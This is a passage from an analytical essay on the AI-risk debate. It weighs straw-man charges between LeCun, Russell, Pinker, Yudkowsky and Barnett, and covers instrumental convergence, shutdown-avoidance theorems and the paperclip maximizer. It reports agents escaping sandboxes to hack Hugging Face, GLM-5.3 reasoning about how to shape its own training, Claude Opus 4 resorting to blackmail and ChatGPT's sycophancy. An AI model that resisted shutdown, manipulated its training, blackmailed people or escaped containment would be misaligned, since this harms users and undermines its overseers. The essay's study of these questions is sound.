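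Russell restated his point, writing that the behaviors he feared "have nothing to do with putting in emotions of survival, power, domination, etc." LeCun replied that "arguing that emotions of survival etc will inevitably lead to dangerous behavior" missed the point. This is a plain straw man, since Russell had not argued that, but it takes up only one sentence of LeCun's comment. In the rest, he asked why designers would be "so stupid as to not include brakes" and repeated his real argument, that they can avoid the behavior with simple terms in the objective.

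### Facebook's objective

LeCun's best example of correction was his employer, Facebook, which he said had changed its objective when bad effects appeared. He wrote that it had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

Russell said this supported his point. Facebook had stopped because it had chosen the wrong objective, he said, and it had put that objective into a system that was super-powerful, though not super-smart, because it reached billions of people for hours a day. The example weakens LeCun's claim that only very stupid people would give a powerful system a bad objective, since Facebook's engineers were not stupid. But they did notice the mistake and change the objective, as LeCun said people would. The system could not resist the change, so the episode can't show what would happen with one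 that could.

Bengio summarized the dispute more carefully than either side had. In his account, LeCun and Zador thought people would be stupid to build a drive for dominance into machines, while Russell thought dangerous behavior could arise without such a drive, from an imperfect objective and the subgoals that serve it. LeCun and Zador answered that people could add protective rules and, if those failed, build machines to police other machines. Russell doubted that anyone could specify the rules completely, and Bengio took him to fear that the police machines might be misaligned too. Bengio guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1% risk to human existence.

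LeCun then proposed that they agreed on several things, including that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective that people somehow could not modify. Bengio replied that more powerful systems can exploit a flawed objective more easily and do more damage, which may leave little time to react.

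That is a fair statement of the disagreement, and it has nothing to do with the Terminator. The straw-man charge therefore holds against the *Scientific American* article and mostly fails against LeCun's side of the Facebook thread. But few of the magazine's readers will have followed that thread, and LeCun and Zador's article addressed only a version of the argument that is easier to rebut.

### Theorems about power

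One example cannot show that machines with most goals would resist being switched off. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student, spent the summer of 2019 looking for a general proof. The theorems he and his colleagues later published apply to Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, which often exist where an agent can be shut down. In these cases, for most possible reward functions, the best policy keeps more options open and avoids shutdown.

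Suppose an agent can end up in one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and someone assigns a reward to each at random. Being switched off has the highest reward only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the agent does best by staying on, whichever of the remaining three states has the highest reward.

The result gives Russell's side a precise version of instrumental convergence, but it doesn't refute LeCun. Engineers don't choose objectives at random, so a fact about most reward functions may not hold for the ones they pick. Turner later raised a more basic objection, that the theorems treat a reward function as the agent's goal. He came to regard this as a serious misconception about how AI training works. Training uses reward to adjust the network's parameters, which doesn't guarantee that the finished system will pursue reward. Neither the theorems about optimal policies nor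 the coffee robot example therefore establishes what a trained system will do.

### How many experts know the argument

LeCun knew about instrumental convergence and rejected it, but other skeptics may never have encountered it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract understates how many had heard of the term, giving the figure as 21%.) Experts who were more familiar with it were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, though the correlation was weak, at −0.23.

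Field suggests that skepticism may owe more to unfamiliarity than to disagreement, and that the public mostly hears cartoonish versions of the argument. If so, some skeptics attack the Terminator version because it is the only one they know. But the survey doesn't establish this. About one person in ten replied to the emailed invitation, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a fellowship that Field belonged to. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the vocabulary. 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which means many respondents accepted something like the idea without knowing its name.

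Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four texts. One was Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", the Edge comment in which he accused skeptics of ignoring the substantial arguments. Readers rated it the most convincing of the four, but none of the texts produced a clear change in opinion. This is some evidence against the view that skeptics only need to hear the argument properly stated.

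### LeCun since the exchange

In 2019 LeCun gave another reason not to worry. He wrote that almost no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world to achieve an objective. Until somebody did, those in the debate were "arguing about the sex of angels". He has since set out to build such a machine. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes in part, he called for systems that "can plan actions" in order to "fulfill an objective". Russell's argument is about such systems, although LeCun still expects people to give them safe objectives.

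By 2026 LeCun had left Meta, Facebook's parent company, and founded AMI Labs. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that he told her he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. When she asked about recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He called such incidents "totally preventable".

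Russell could have used the same incident, because he has warned since 2014 about machines that do what people asked and cause harm anyway. LeCun had argued that nobody able to build a dangerous machine would be foolish enough to leave out the safeguards, and he was now describing a leading company whose safeguards didn't work. LeCun can fairly reply that the agents were nowhere near superintelligent and that better engineers would have contained them. He also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded" and spoke of "paranoia" among safety-minded staff, which is abuse but not a straw man.

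On October 12, 2026, LeCun told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction. As Park Ji-eun (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, he argued that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no machine with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and rule humanity. This answers advocates who predict a sudden leap, but not Bengio, who worried in the 2019 thread about a gradual increase in power.

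Researchers can now look for instrumental reasoning in working systems. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but the researchers warn that similar reasoning could preserve bad goals.

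This resembles Omohundro's chess robot guarding its goal against change, but the model may be imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, including two decades of essays about machines that protect their goals. N8 Programs (2026), in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, quotes GLM-5.3 describing resistance to shutdown as a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced" because of "P(Doom) reasoning". P(doom) is advocates' slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the model presumably picked it up from them. Højmark and Newman's best guess is instead that the habit grew out of the model's reasoning during training about how to earn rewards. Both explanations could be partly right, since training can strengthen a pattern that a model first copied from text. The two researchers want such reasoning studied throughout training, which might show when it first appears and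 whether rewards make it more common.

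## 2020 to 2026: the paperclip maximizer and how it is misread

Skeptics have mocked the paperclip maximizer more than any other example. It is an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips. Bostrom (2003) used it twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first to show that artificial minds need not have human motives. A superintelligence could have serving humanity as its only goal, or it could aim only to make as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he suggested that a paperclip maximizer could come about if a "well-meaning team of programmers" made a big mistake in designing its goals. The machine would then turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

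Bostrom doesn't explain what the mistake is, and nobody in his story asks for paperclips. He doesn't predict disaster, either. He ends the paper by recommending that people build superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, because it could help prevent other catastrophes.

Yudkowsky has since given the example a more specific meaning. In his version, people try to give an AI a useful goal, but its internal processes produce a different one that looks completely arbitrary to us. The best way to satisfy that goal happens to be filling space with tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Specialists call this an inner alignment failure, while in an outer alignment failure people specify the wrong goal. The forum LessWrong renamed its encyclopedia entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*.

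It isn't clear who thought of the example first. An old version of LessWrong's entry *Paperclip maximizer* credited Bostrom. Later versions credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then Yudkowsky alone. The earliest known message that mentions the example is one Yudkowsky sent to a mailing list on March 11, 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference. But Bostrom must have written the paper some time before he presented it, so the dates don't show who was first.

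The documents also don't confirm that the example was originally meant to teach Yudkowsky's lesson. His 2003 message mentions an intelligence devoted to making paperclips but doesn't explain how it got that goal. His later *Paperclip maximizer* defines the machine by what it maximizes, the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, and doesn't explain the goal's origin either. He remembers an earlier message about losing control of an AI's goal, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it.

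### The foolish designer and the stupid machine

Advocates reject the idea that the paperclip maximizer is a forecast. LessWrong's entry says paperclips make a good illustration partly because such a machine is "very unlikely to be implemented". Advocates also reject the idea that the example requires a foolish designer who gives a powerful machine a single silly goal. In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter about people who read it this way, and called the lesson they drew "false and not valuable".

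Many of those people were themselves AI-risk advocates. *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, a LessWrong post from January 2023, pointed out that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and several popular introductions to AI risk tell the story of a machine that does what its makers literally asked. One reader wondered why Yudkowsky had waited a decade to object. The same version appears on the website of CSER, a Cambridge institute that studies existential risk. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, someone programs a machine to get as many paper clips as possible, and the moral is "'Harmless' goal, bad programming, end of the human race". A skeptic who attacks the story of the foolish designer is therefore attacking something advocates do tell the public.

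The third reading is that the machine is too stupid to know what people meant. Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) discusses a MIRI example in which an AI programmed to maximize human happiness finds it easiest to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore wrote that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, and asked why we should then call the machine superintelligent. He concluded that advocates must believe in a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which a machine can never doubt the reasoning behind its conclusions. He argued that such a design would contradict itself, because a superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong.

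Rob Bensinger of MIRI had answered an earlier version of this in 2013, with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. He argued that programmers have to write the machine's goal before it can understand much of anything, and that it will still pursue that goal even if it later understands human values better than they do. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore on LessWrong, attributes the same view to Yudkowsky. In this view, the AI would listen to its programmers' protests, understand that they now regard its goal as a mistake, and pursue it anyway.

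Unlike most skeptics, Loosemore names his opponents and quotes them at length. He also sees that the story makes sense only if the machine answers "I don't care". But he treats the machine's goal as a conclusion that better evidence could overturn. An example in MIRI's research agenda shows why this is wrong. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't give up contraceptives, because learning about their origins gives them no new desire. The infallibility doctrine he attributes to advocates is a straw man, because their argument doesn't depend on it.

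Advocates helped create the confusion. Loosemore quotes Muehlhauser and a co-author describing a "Golem Genie" that recognizes only precisely specified rules and values, and the CSER article describes an agent that "lacks common sense". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell began her 2019 New York Times article, *We Shouldn't be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'*, with intelligent machines "catastrophically misinterpreting human desires", so she also attributed the failure to the machine's understanding.

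Loosemore had a better argument about design. He thought the scenarios assumed a machine that stores its goal as an explicit statement and calculates how well each action serves it. A mind could instead work by satisfying many weak constraints at once, so that its goals depend on context and no single error ruins them. He said that about seven billion human minds worked this way, while no general intelligence of the explicit kind existed. This challenges an assumption that advocates made, but it doesn't prove that the weak-constraint design is safe, since humans do terrible things.

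### Pinker and Russell in 2020

Pinker gave the brilliant-but-stupid objection its widest audience. In the extract from *Enlightenment Now* in Popular Science, he called the scenarios self-refuting because they require people to be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, but so moronic that they give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require the AI to be able to rewire brains, but to be so imbecilic that it makes elementary mistakes about what people want. He counts understanding people as part of intelligence, so he thought only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting the lamp with a pistol.

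The claim about the machine is the misreading that Bensinger had answered. The objection about people is serious, and LeCun made it too, but "self-refuting" is still too strong, because someone can be brilliant at building something and careless about what it will do.

In June 2020 Pinker repeated the argument in a debate with Russell that the Future of Life Institute published. He divided the warnings into those about a will to power and those, which he thought more common, about collateral damage from a machine that relentlessly pursues one goal. He pointed out that even a car has brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as the goal of getting from A to B. He said nobody has to warn engineers against giving a machine one vague goal and control of the planet.

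Russell replied that Pinker was "putting up one straw man after another". He said Bostrom does not think paperclips are among the more likely ways for the human race to end. Bostrom meant the example to show how badly people judge the consequences of goals that seem innocent.

Judged by the four questions, this charge is only partly right. Pinker did not name Bostrom, and he described the paperclip story as a scare that its authors "intended seriously", which blurs the difference between an illustration and a forecast. But his main complaint was about the single goal, and Bostrom's machine does have one. Pinker also answered that he had been "mindful to avoid" straw men. He said the AI that gives people tumors to cure cancer came from Russell's own book, and he was right; Russell had just called it "my example".

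Russell had a better reply on the number of goals. However many goals people give a machine, he argued, together they amount to one ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will leave out things people care about. Suppose a program scores plans for fighting cancer. A plan gets one point for every thousand lives it saves, loses one for every billion dollars it costs, and loses 1,000 if it experiments on anyone by force:

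| Plan | Lives saved (thousands) | Cost ($ billions) | Forced experiments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trials | 100 | 20 | No | 80 |
| Forced trials | 300 | 10 | Yes | −710 |
| Voluntary trials of a drug whose manufacture turns the sky orange | 120 | 20 | No | 100 |

The three goals rule out the forced trials, as Pinker would expect. But the program chooses the plan with the orange sky, because nobody thought to list the color of the sky. Russell uses sky color as an example of something people never put on such lists but would be very upset to lose. Adding it to the list fixes this plan but doesn't fix the next omission.

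At first Pinker did not answer the point about rankings, but repeated that "the scare stories all involve systems that are given a single goal", which was true of the stories but not of Russell's argument. Russell explained that the stories are a reply to people who dismiss the risk by suggesting a simple objective, though he didn't name any. He compared the stories to the philosopher G. E. Moore's objections to defining good as pleasure, which nobody dismisses as naive.

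Pinker then returned the charge, saying the real straw man was the machine with a single goal, such as maximizing human happiness. He doubted that AI researchers needed a warning against building one. Hibbard's 2001 proposal about happiness comes close to such a machine, so the example is at worst a weak man, and Russell had already addressed the stronger version, a machine with a thousand goals. Russell answered that the difference between one goal and many was a red herring. He said that if Pinker thought the right goal was easy to specify, he should write it out, and others would look for ways it could fail.

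Pinker also wanted engineers to test any system thoroughly before giving it control of anything. Russell doubted that testing could provide much confidence, because testers would have to simulate every way a system could use the world to reach its objective. He said Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed an error in the multiplication circuit.

Pinker now gave a better answer to the point about rankings by distinguishing a machine that ranks all possible futures and may use any means from "tools that solve specific problems". A tool with a narrow job and little power does not need a complete list of human values. Russell responded to Pinker's doubt that superintelligence is possible, but not to this distinction. AI companies have since built general-purpose agents as well as tools, so the distinction is now more useful as advice than as a description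 of the industry.

Russell's complaint about the will to dominance is harder to test, because he said only that no "serious" thinker in the field held that view, and anyone who did could be called unserious. Russell had also conceded in 2014 that some people argued badly about machines turning evil. Pinker named no one who believed in a will to power, but he immediately went on to discuss self-preservation as a subgoal and then collateral damage, so Russell's complaint applies only to the first part of what Pinker said.

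Pinker also attacked the argument, which he attributed to some people in the field, that since extinction would be almost infinitely bad, even a minuscule chance of it deserves attention. By that logic, he said, we should prepare for toxic killer gerbils. Russell asked whether Pinker would still dismiss the gerbils if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed them. The argument Pinker described is a real one, but Russell wasn't making it. Russell thought superintelligence was likely by the end of the century, and he also said he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that it would destroy us, because early warnings would probably lead people to fix the problem or restrict the technology.

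Russell also made some mistakes in describing his opponents' views. He compared the idea of solving the problem without mentioning it to the attitude of the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, but Pinker had not asked for silence. Pinker wanted engineers to anticipate failures, and thought that talk of human extinction was a poor way to do it. Russell also retold his exchange with LeCun as a neat dialogue in which LeCun admits that Facebook dropped click-through "because it was the incorrect objective", but Russell had drawn that conclusion himself in the 2019 thread.

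In 2022 Pinker went back to his original wording. In an exchange with Aaronson about whether AI would keep improving as models grew, he cited the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination" as an example of muddled thinking. He didn't name anyone who thought this. By then he had debated the subgoal argument with Russell and offered reasons for rejecting it, so he can't have thought this was the other side's best argument. The straw-man charge is more justified here than it was in 2020.

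### Understanding and caring

By 2023 the language model GPT-4 usually did what its users meant, and some critics concluded that MIRI had been wrong to expect machines to misunderstand human values. MIRI's defenders answered that it had never expected this, and had always worried about what machines would care about.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) agreed with the defenders on that point and urged readers not to think otherwise. It made a narrower claim about MIRI's picture of how to make a safe AI, in which someone must first specify a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and then get the AI to care about maximizing it. Barnett argued that MIRI had thought both tasks hard. He thought GPT-4 made the first look much easier, because people can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible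 answer, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about the answer.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), one of the texts in dispute. In the essay, a device called the Outcome Pump keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you set the pump to move her as far as possible from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. In the preface, Yudkowsky protests that people now misrepresent the essay as proof that he expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He writes that the story isn't about an AI and that its point is how much information it takes to describe what people value.

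The older texts support him on this. The pump has no mind and takes no instructions in English, so it cannot misunderstand anything. The essay concludes that a safe genie must share all of a person's criteria for judging outcomes. In 2003 Bostrom even suggested asking a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request. MIRI's research agenda warned that it is not enough for a system to have the intelligence to figure out what its makers intended.

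But the texts also support Barnett. In the same essay, Yudkowsky wrote that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", a claim about how hard it is to specify a goal. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and the first problem he identified was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become this good with language so early.

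Yudkowsky's preface names no critic, but Barnett confirms that some people do misrepresent MIRI in the way it describes, so Yudkowsky is not attacking a hollow man. The preface does not answer Barnett's own, better-informed version of the criticism. Soares did engage with that version. He first took Barnett to be making the cruder claim, and apologized when Barnett corrected him. He then argued that the hard part of specifying values was always finding a goal that remains good when something very powerful optimizes for it, not answering moral questions as well as an ordinary person.

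That could matter even if a model's moral judgment is excellent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it mistakes one terrible plan in 10,000 for the best plan imaginable. Someone who asks it about ten plans has only about a 0.1% chance of encountering such a mistake. A machine that searches a million plans for the highest rating will encounter about 100 and will probably choose one. This is a reason to doubt that GPT-4's judgment solves the problem, but it does not show that Barnett misread the older texts, since the broom fails over something far simpler.

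### An argument told in parables

Barnett returned to the subject after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. By then he was a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book was very hard to answer because it was "more of an extended metaphor than an argument". Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is a story, and one of the book's three parts is entirely about a fictional AI called Sable. In the chapter with the main argument, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 about an invented company, and found almost no empirical research.

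Still, they managed to restate the book's thesis fairly in two sentences, though the parables made this harder. The thesis is that AIs trained by methods like today's will end up with preferences very different from ours, and that once they are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They also quote the book at length, so readers can check the summary against it.

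Critics can be tempted to refute a parable's imagery instead of its argument. In their online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to young dragons that someone tries to enslave. They say it hardly matters how fast the dragons grow, because once mature they will all "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed of their growth matters. That is true, but it doesn't address the argument about AI. Their real answer is that AIs will pass through a long period in which they are neither helpless nor unstoppable, as Microsoft is now, and that people can use that time to find and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

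The critics are less fair about what the theory predicts. They write that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. But they also quote Yudkowsky and Soares saying that an AI's friendly behavior is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it over and over until it behaved that way. People who believe this would not expect to catch many plots. The critics reply that one could be just as suspicious of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office, but nobody trained the colleague to do that.

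Barnett and colleagues have a stronger case when they complain that a theory compatible with both friendly and unfriendly behavior is very difficult to test. Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence in the appendix, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update. They argue that such cases are just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, antisemitism and flattery are typical human behaviors, and so fit a theory of human drives better.

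One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the dispute over "alien" was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous. The reader accepted that this was not the book's argument, but wished the critics had strengthened the case before refuting it. That would have been generous, but fairness doesn't require it, because the critics had set out to answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who chose to argue from alien preferences.
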